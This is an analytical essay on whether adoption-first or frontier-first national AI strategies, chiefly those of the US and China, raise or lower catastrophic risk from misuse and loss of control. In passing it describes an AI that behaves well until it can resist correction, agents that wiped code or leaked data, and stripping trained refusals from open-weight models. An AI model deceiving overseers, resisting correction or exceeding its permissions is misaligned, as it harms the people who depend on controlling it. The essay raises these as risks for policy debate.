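# Catastrophic risk under adoption-first and frontier-first national AI strategies

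## The two strategies and the catastrophes at stake

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what its country should build, use and sell in artificial intelligence. Governments that compete in AI have to rank capability against adoption. A state with a frontier-first strategy aims above all to build the most capable AI models before its rivals do. A state with an adoption-first strategy cares more about getting its AI used as widely as possible, at home and abroad, than about leading in capability. The choice affects catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events, though people usually argue about which country will come out ahead.

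American legislators faced this choice in April 2025, when several House committees held hearings on China's progress in AI shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Just Security's *Shaping the World's AI Future*, an essay on the questions those hearings raised, describes one option as building the most advanced technology, "potentially at the cost of widespread global adoption", and the other as getting possibly weaker models into use quickly and at scale.

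Most governments would like to pursue both strategies, and they can while money and chips are plentiful. When resources are scarce, they have to choose. A country with too few advanced chips must decide whether to use them to train a larger model or to run existing models for millions of users. A finance ministry can subsidise a laboratory or the factories that might use its products. A minister with limited time can work on finding power for a giant training cluster or on persuading hospitals to use existing models. Under these definitions, a government that publicly supports adoption but sends its scarce chips to the largest training runs is frontier-first.

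A shortage of money can also make a country appear to follow a strategy that nobody chose. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." A company in that position will build cheaper models whatever its government prefers. This matters for forecasting risk because a larger budget would end the shortage but might not change a preference for adoption.

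### How the United States and China mix the two

Analysts commonly cast the United States as frontier-first and China as adoption-first. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a JPMorganChase report on the rivalry, treats the two approaches as "different theories of how AI competition is won". The American theory is that frontier capability turns into a strategic advantage nobody can challenge, while the Chinese theory is that scale of use, cheap models and AI built into physical machinery will matter more in the end. This contrast seems right as a description of emphasis, but the two governments' own documents are much more mixed.

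The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, demands that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and lead in applying them. It identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It also calls for exporting the whole AI stack (chips, cloud services, models and applications) as a package to every country willing to join an American alliance, arguing that countries that cannot buy American systems will turn to America's rivals.

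All this is presented through race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. The plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", and the White House web page for it, *AI Action Plan*, opens with "a race to achieve global dominance". But the winner on that page is "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem", which is closer to a measure of adoption than of capability. States can race to spread their models as well as to improve them, so any haste that comes from racing could affect adoption as well as frontier development.

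China's central government, the State Council (2025), set targets for how widely AI is used. In its August 2025 opinions on the "AI+" initiative, it called for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Council wants AI used in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. It backs open-source models, describes AI as an international public good, and promises to help poorer countries build their own abilities. The same document also includes aims that would suit any frontier-first state: stronger base models, new model architectures, better AI chips and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. By mid-2026 China was using a domestically built cluster of 100,000 processors, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

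Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of business in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the openness of Chinese models grew out of commercial competition and is not simply state policy. He says Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to win customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. Alibaba is now debating whether free release costs it too much revenue. Graylin grants that Beijing can direct these companies when it thinks a critical national interest is at stake.

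Graylin also puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. His figure deserves some caution because he is arguing against broad American chip controls, and the usage rankings he cites alongside it measure popularity, which depends heavily on price. But even if the gap were several times as long, Chinese companies would still be training models near the frontier, whether or not Beijing is racing to superintelligence.

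The two countries' strategies also depend on each other, and some of America's AI adoption runs on Chinese models. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service.

### Spending and use

Spending, most of it private, is the clearest evidence that the United States leans towards the frontier. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies and projected that their capital spending on AI would double that year to $139 billion. The comparable figure for American data centres was about $800 billion. Company statements support the American figure. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly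 three times the level of two years earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported at the end of October that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion.

These sums are an imperfect guide to priorities, because a data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand for the company's services still exceeded supply, so a good part of the construction is for adoption.

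Spending figures probably understate China's AI effort as well. In a note reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, Goldman Sachs estimates that China's data-centre capacity had reached 60% of the American level by mid-2025. Its analysts say spending looks so much lower because building costs less in China and because the state leads much of the investment, with 2 trillion yuan planned for computing networks between 2026 and 2030. The 60% doesn't measure the number or quality of the chips inside the data centres, though, and Rhodium Group found that chip shortages had held Chinese companies back. Rhodium's analysts expect further state money to go to chips rather than to the laboratories that train frontier models. That choice, made under scarcity, is hard to classify as adoption-first or frontier-first because a country can use more chips for either strategy.

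Figures on use are harder to interpret, because estimates for China differ more than fourfold. China's official internet information centre counted more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate above 50%, Xinhua reported. CSIS, drawing on Microsoft's estimates from November 2025, puts the share at 15.4% of working-age Chinese, or about 150 million people, against 26.3% of working-age Americans. Growth between the two dates is unlikely to explain the gap. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own platforms and corrects for market share and internet access, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. The American figure is probably sounder. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use among working-age Americans at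 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, 21st in the world and far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%. By the second quarter the American share had risen to 33.0% and the world's to 18.8%, according to a Chinese news report on the next edition, ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The two surveys of organisations that CSIS compares do not settle who is ahead either. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, although the Americans were slightly ahead in full implementation. McKinsey's survey of March 2025 found the two regions almost level, at 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America. China's lead is clearest in factories, where it had about two million industrial robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had fewer than 400,000. More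 than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). "Adoption-first" therefore describes China's aim, since the figures do not show that it has overtaken the United States in adopting AI.

### How models reach their users

The effect of adoption on risk depends heavily on whether people use open-weight or hosted models. These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training the models on data. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw access.

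According to the American plan, open weights are useful because many businesses and public bodies hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor, and because academic researchers often need the weights to run rigorous experiments. But as Graylin observes of Chinese releases, once people run a model on their own machines, the laboratory that made it cannot track in detail what they do with it. By his count, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads, and other developers had made more than 180,000 modified versions.

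Developers use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Training can teach a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The provider of a hosted model controls all three. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and monitoring, and can weaken the trained refusals with further training.

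In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outside body checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws, help a novice grow a pathogen, or deceive the people overseeing it. Under the American plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, is to do part of this work by assessing frontier systems for national security risks together with their developers. If testers miss a problem in a hosted model, the provider can still withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.

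### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for example by cyberattack or biological attack. The model does what its user wants in these cases. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct, which can happen even if everyone involved means well.

The American plan is much more explicit about misuse than the State Council's document, which refers in general terms to keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The American plan says that frontier systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It comes close to discussing loss of control when it acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood",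 but it treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Graylin lists both misuse by bad actors and runaway AI among the dangers the two countries share.

How much warning people get depends partly on takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If that takes many years, developers can study the faults of one generation of models before building the next, and governments have time to react. If it takes months, a mistake in a single system may become impossible to fix before anyone understands it.

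Each strategy has a causal story that connects it to one of these catastrophes. Both stories are hypotheses at this point.

The frontier scenario begins with race framing, in which several states, or the companies they favour, come to believe that one of them will win. Each has at best a small lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. A month of extra testing shortens the lead by a month, so developers cut tests short, or release a model before they understand the results, and they move their best people from safety research to capability. Eventually one of them deploys a system that is very capable but not quite what its makers intended, and by the time they notice, they can no longer correct it.

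Each step of this argument could fail. A developer with a comfortable lead might use some of it to work on safety. Companies may keep testing regardless of what their rivals do, because they could lose customers and damage their reputations. Longer testing helps only where tests can find the fault, and according to the U.S. government's own plan, technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

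Under an adoption-first strategy, a government wants its country's models used everywhere, so it favours models that are cheap, come with few conditions and often have open weights. These models reach many people whom no provider can monitor or cut off. A few of those people want to cause mass harm but have so far lacked the skill, and the models supply part of it. The open-weight lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one, gives society some chance to prepare by repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The adaptation buffer is the whole period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and energetic promotion could shorten it.

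This story also has weak points. The models that governments promote may be too limited to help with the worst attacks, or their safeguards may hold up better than critics expect. Defenders also get the new tools. The American plan describes AI systems as potentially excellent for defence, and expresses hope that operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure will stay ahead of attackers by adopting them.

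The two stories also overlap. Frontier laboratories create the dangerous capabilities that later spread, and the U.S. government regards the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. Wide adoption puts AI systems in more factories, networks and government offices, so a system that nobody could correct could do more damage.

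## The case that leading the frontier is safer

People who defend a frontier-first strategy on safety grounds accept most of the frontier scenario, including that developers who are level with their rivals will cut safety work short. They want one careful side to get far enough ahead that it can slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, made this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made it again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on American and Chinese AI, sets out the policies the company wants. Anthropic would profit from rules that held back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to be careful with its claims about those competitors but doesn't make the argument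 wrong.

### Someone will build it, so it matters who

The argument starts from Amodei's claim that stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is simple (a great deal of data and computing power) and that if one company refused to follow it, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he expects authoritarian governments to carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to do the same.

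Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. The contrast holds only if a few months' lead in AI would be decisive; otherwise, a state would gain little by cheating, and a treaty would be easier to keep.

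Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts part of this. In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview recorded in June 2026, he says that if Google gave up AI tomorrow, progress would continue the day after. But he thinks governments could impose a slowdown if Washington and Beijing agreed to it. So the claim that someone will build powerful AI regardless rests largely on a judgement that the two governments won't agree.

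If powerful AI is coming anyway, the first developer to reach it takes a risk on everyone's behalf, and a more careful developer in second place cannot undo the leader's mistake. Amodei adds that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may extend its lead. Anthropic argues that American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, and reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Publication is an imperfect measure of care, since a laboratory can test without publishing.

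Much of the argument's force comes from the fear of permanent dictatorship. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think that a dictatorship with powerful AI could make its rule permanent, because it could police its population without willing human enforcers. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but it need not involve mass death, and some humans would still control events. Someone mainly concerned with engineered pandemics or uncontrollable AI should give this part of the case less weight and look harder at whether a lead improves safety.

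### A lead as time to spend

Aschenbrenner writes that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" parts of it. For example, it could delay for six months when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, or move a large share of its computing power from building more capable models to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A six-month delay would leave a developer with a 24-month lead still 18 months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead four months behind.

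Amodei also writes that democracies can "spend" a buffer on building AI more carefully. When ChinaTalk asked him how he could warn about races and still support export controls, he answered that the two positions were not really opposed. He fears that if the United States and China are level at every stage, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

The current American lead is too short to use in this way. Anthropic puts it at several months or more, Mallaby at eight months, and Graylin, as noted earlier, at two to three. A six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Supporters of this argument therefore need the lead to grow before anyone can use much of it.

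Some safety work requires a much shorter lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America's advantage in computing power is so large that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. If that is right, a developer does not need a two-year lead to test its models properly, and a short lead is a poor reason to skip the tests. A long lead would matter for a long pause, or for an alignment problem that takes many months to solve.

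### Chip controls as a safety measure

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and data centres. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that someone will probably build very powerful AI within those years. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. The company believes these controls, combined with action against the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

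Chip controls fit a safety argument better than a crash programme does, because they slow the follower, which in principle lengthens the lead without the leader moving any faster. It is much less certain how many months of lead a given advantage in chips provides, and Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close despite years of controls. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented foreign data centres, copying and the talent of Chinese researchers.

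Mallaby doesn't oppose the controls in themselves, but he would relax them somewhat if China agreed to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. He says the Trump administration officials he has met talk at length about staying ahead of China but have nothing to say about that danger.

### What a leader could do with its position

A country that is ahead decides who gets a new capability first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners so that they could fix their software. The company points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model earlier, the Chinese government would have had first access. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, China does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. That delay would lengthen the adaptation buffer, as long as American developers kept the weights closed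 in the meantime.

The country that leads the frontier might also set the rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Amodei hopes that the benefits of membership would draw in most of the world. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in exchange China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of weapons. His precedent is nuclear policy, where America offered help with civilian technology to countries that accepted non-proliferation.

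This plan depends on China taking no drastic action while it loses the race. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike on the leading country's computing clusters before that country's advantage becomes irreversible.

### Competing without trying to dominate

That danger is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want states to compete in AI but oppose a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that an American "Manhattan Project" to build it would be easy to see from space and easy to attack. China would have reason to stop the project, because a superintelligence would threaten China's survival whether or not America could control it.

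Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that fails, it can turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, to missiles. They think this situation largely exists already. They hope that fear of sabotage will postpone superintelligence and push states to accept inspections, which would let each side show that it was not using its data centres for anything threatening.

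States would compete over chip factories, drones and the use of AI in their armies and economies. The three authors recall that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. This is partly an adoption-first argument. They also support chip controls, more to keep powerful hardware from terrorists and small pariah states than to hold China back. They hope China will track its own chips for the same reason. They would ban openly releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

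*Superintelligence Strategy* only partly supports the idea that leading is safer. A longer lead relieves the leader of pressure to hurry, but it also gives the follower a stronger reason to attack before it is too late. Deterrence has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, and carrying out those strikes could lead to nuclear war.

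The political scientist Sarah Kreps favours speed for a different reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She fears a long period in which governments know that artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields) is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. States in that position assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast progress that other governments could observe would shorten this period, whoever was ahead.

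Kreps's argument depends on openness, and she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Her argument also depends on timing. She puts general AI 15 to 30 years away, while Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be one or two years away. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody hurries. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same volume, argues that the pace itself is the problem, because it tempts developers to cut corners on systems they do not know how to control reliably.

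### Would the leader really slow down?

A lead gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader can instead use that time to build a more capable model and extend its lead. Amodei writes that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made, and that this makes it very hard to impose any restraint. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If the leader were slowing down to be cautious, its lead would usually shrink, unless chip controls were slowing the follower even more.

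A national lead is also different from a company's lead. An American laboratory that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American laboratory, and that rival will put it under just as much pressure to release its models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if capability far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

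Amodei's answer is to bind all the companies by law. In his June essay he calls for qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Such a law would slow all American developers together, so none would lose its place by being careful. This is a good answer, but it makes the safety case for a lead depend on legislation as well as chip controls, because the controls alone would gain America time without requiring any company to use it for safety.

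### Could theft or copying erase the lead?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even the weights of a model able to do AI research. A thief with those weights could start improving the model at once, perhaps with less caution than its original developer. A six-month pause by the leader would then let the thief overtake it. For this reason, supporters of a lead treat protecting weights as a safety measure, and Amodei wants the law to require strong security and regular penetration tests.

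Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company can keep out a superpower. They think trying to do so would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists. Brundage also thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers.

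A developer can copy a model's abilities without breaking into any systems, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it with American models. This is a problem for a government that wants both a long lead and worldwide sales, because each new market for a hosted model gives copiers more places to open accounts.

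Chip controls can limit the damage when a model is stolen or distilled. A state that steals a model still needs computing power to adapt and run it, and Brundage expects this to be the main constraint on thieves. Anthropic says distillation also requires a minimum amount of computing power. This argument is reasonable if the worry is a race between states, where the number of copies working on AI research could matter a great deal. Chip controls help much less against misuse, because a terrorist group may need only one working copy.

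### How to tell whether a lead is being spent

Outsiders could check whether a developer is using its lead for safety by looking for finished models it holds back and testing periods that get longer as rivals fall further behind. Such a developer would stop to fix any serious problem that tests found and let its lead shrink. Developers could also publish how they divide computing power between capability and alignment research, and let auditors check the figures. A government serious about using a national lead for safety would eventually block a release by one of its own leading companies.

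At least one company appears to have given up some of its lead for safety. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to start a race. Published plans are weaker evidence that a company will use its lead this way. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had achieved two goals on its safety roadmap, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review. This work may well be valuable, but a company could do it without giving up any of its lead. If rivals fell further behind and the leader still released models just as quickly, with equally short tests, that would be strong evidence that it was not using its lead to improve safety.

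## The case that spreading AI widely is safer

Amodei and Aschenbrenner value a lead so highly because they expect a decisive moment within a few years. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that one is coming. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when the real contest is a marathon of diffusion, in which countries spread AI through their economies. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said this contest will last decades and has "no obvious finish line".

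Ding's argument is about national power. The claim that an adoption-first strategy makes catastrophe less likely requires several further steps, most of which come from other people.

### Why Ding expects a marathon

Ding classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy, as electricity did. The benefits of such technologies come late because firms have to reorganise around them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that factory owners gained little at first from installing electric motors. The gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, when owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Ding adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but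 by 1970 the United States had adopted it most widely.

Ding is arguing against an older theory that countries become dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in a few leading industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* presents both views. Ding thinks a country's "diffusion capacity" matters more, meaning its ability to get new technology from top laboratories to small businesses in Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai. By this measure, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023, China is far from being a scientific superpower. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he says he found slow diffusion in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Armed forces also took decades to electrify, and the main effects were in communications, transport and logistics.

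This history is good evidence about how slowly organisations change, but weaker evidence about AI, which might do some of the reorganising itself. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Ding and Allan Dafoe forecast that AI will take decades to spread if it follows the path of earlier technologies. Ding allows that self-improving AI could be different, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and he expects a whole economy to need far longer to adjust. One small team's early experience is weak evidence, though, because better models may leave less to clean up.

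### From a longer race to a safer one

The first safety argument is that developers have much less reason to rush testing if the benefits of AI build up over decades. In a short race, a developer that spends three extra months on testing might lose everything, but three months is less than 1% of a 30-year period.

The closest Ding comes to making this argument is in a footnote, where he says he isn't convinced that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also recommends treating AI competition as a long-term contest, and says a longer view would help the United States make smarter decisions about national security and public welfare.

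These arguments can reduce haste only if the people making the decisions believe them. A laboratory whose executives expect superintelligence in two years will not slow down because a political scientist expects a long contest. Companies also compete for customers every quarter, however long the contest between countries lasts. And a lead in adoption might become permanent. Analysts at RAND have modelled a "decisive economic advantage", in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch the leader. A government that expected this would have good reason to rush deployment.

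Adoption also does little to slow the frontier unless it takes resources away from frontier development. The Institute for Progress proposes shifting resources if companies automate AI research and some of that work crosses a danger threshold set in advance. Policy would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff out of that work and into running and applying existing models, or into making models and society safer.

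The next step in the safety argument is that wide use exposes failures while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had already spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something dangerous.

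Brian Jackson of RAND is less sure that the failures will stay small. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he lists AI agents that have wiped companies' code or leaked sensitive information, and says such minor incidents could be a sign that people are learning. But he also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because there is little time to notice and correct an error. AI agents act quickly, and companies are adding them to systems that are already like this. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five firms had mature governance of autonomous agents.

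Some dangerous failures may not appear first in a smaller form. People will notice within days if a model misreads invoices, but a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction would pass every earlier test, and years of good service in factories and offices would only make people trust it more. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI to detect it. If they are wrong, the argument from small failures is much less reassuring.

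Wide use should also build skills and defences. More people would learn to audit, monitor and shut down AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Security teams benefit too. Google, for example, has added language models to its automated tools for finding flaws in open-source software.

Governments that want wide adoption also have a political reason to take care, which Klaassen and McDonald (2026) put at the centre of their case in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. People will not willingly use AI they distrust, so these governments need outside evaluation and thorough testing. They cite a poll in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. But by the same reasoning, Beijing has less need to test its models to win people over. Public trust is also likely to depend on visible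 problems such as lost jobs and wrong diagnoses, which a developer could fix without addressing the risk of an engineered pandemic.

### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss catastrophe directly and make the fullest safety case for spreading AI. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, expect its large economic effects to take decades, and reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In lecture slides, Narayanan sums up their advice to policymakers as "improve resilience, promote diffusion."

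They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as chip export controls, developer licences and bans on open-weight models. Because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, they expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive. They also think it is dangerous to depend on a single barrier, because a society that had relied on keeping a model's weights secret would be unprepared if they leaked. Restriction would also leave fewer suppliers, so more users would share the same flaws, as Windows users did when worms spread through their computers in the 2000s.

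Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Measures that build it include early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and payments to people who report software flaws. Governments can guard against biological attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so these measures help whether or not AI supplied the information.

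Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these measures are worthwhile on any view of AI. The exceptions are policies such as encouraging open model releases, which they say would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend such policies and want governments to be ready to change course. This is a large concession, because the part of their programme that most resembles an adoption-first strategy also depends most on their forecast.

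Their evidence for slow adoption covers how much people use AI as well as how many use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could arrive gradually, at least at first, and still be unlike earlier technologies. That seems right, and it matters more for catastrophe than for employment, because a dangerous system can do harm without first transforming the economy.

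Narayanan and Kapoor also see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other by neglecting safety, because a country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but not to develop nuclear power. Their argument holds for accidents whose harm stays local, such as a faulty medical device, but is weaker for disasters that cross borders, as fallout from Chernobyl did. They also explicitly exclude military AI, where a race seems most likely.

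### Five races and the right to develop

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND also reject the idea of a single sprint and instead describe five contests between the United States and China. The two countries compete to innovate, to use AI in their security services, to use it across their economies, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth contest is a possible race to the bottom on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid. They say it could result in misuse, accidental military escalation, or loss of control over a superintelligent system.

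To address these dangers, Kahl and Mitre propose crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, such as sharing information about AI incidents. They also want strict export controls and better security at American laboratories. This is a mixed strategy, and they don't claim that adoption itself makes catastrophe less likely.

Jackson builds on both Ding and the five races, and gives competitive governments a selfish reason to care about safety. He imagines a runner-up that obtains advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents, and eventually accumulates more net benefit. He invented the numbers to show the mechanism, and much of his paper concerns accidents well below the level of a global catastrophe. But a government could accept his reasoning without believing in superintelligence.

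China's official case for spreading AI starts from development, as in the State Council's promise to help poorer countries. In his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference (listed among the resources for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*), Xi Jinping referred to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about American technology controls. This is mainly an argument about fairness. It becomes an argument about catastrophic risk if one adds that countries with their own AI could defend themselves better and would have more reason to accept common rules. Both claims are plausible, but a poor country with a cheap model would still need laboratories to detect an outbreak and staff to repair a hospital's computers.

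### Attackers don't have to wait

The main objection to spreading AI is that attackers get it too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can use a model on the day it is released, while a hospital may need years to replace vulnerable software. So even if Ding is right that AI will take decades to change the balance of power, it could put hospitals at greater risk much sooner.

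Narayanan and Kapoor base their reply on the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds were able to bring down major websites. Software makers responded with safer browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find flaws far faster than humans do. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI can delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months at most, so they would put the effort into defence.

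This is persuasive for software that somebody maintains. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that governments have invested too little in protecting them. Society could recover from the worms and learn from them, but that might not be true of an engineered pathogen. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. A government that promoted its models immediately and paid for defences later would create the danger before the country could withstand it.

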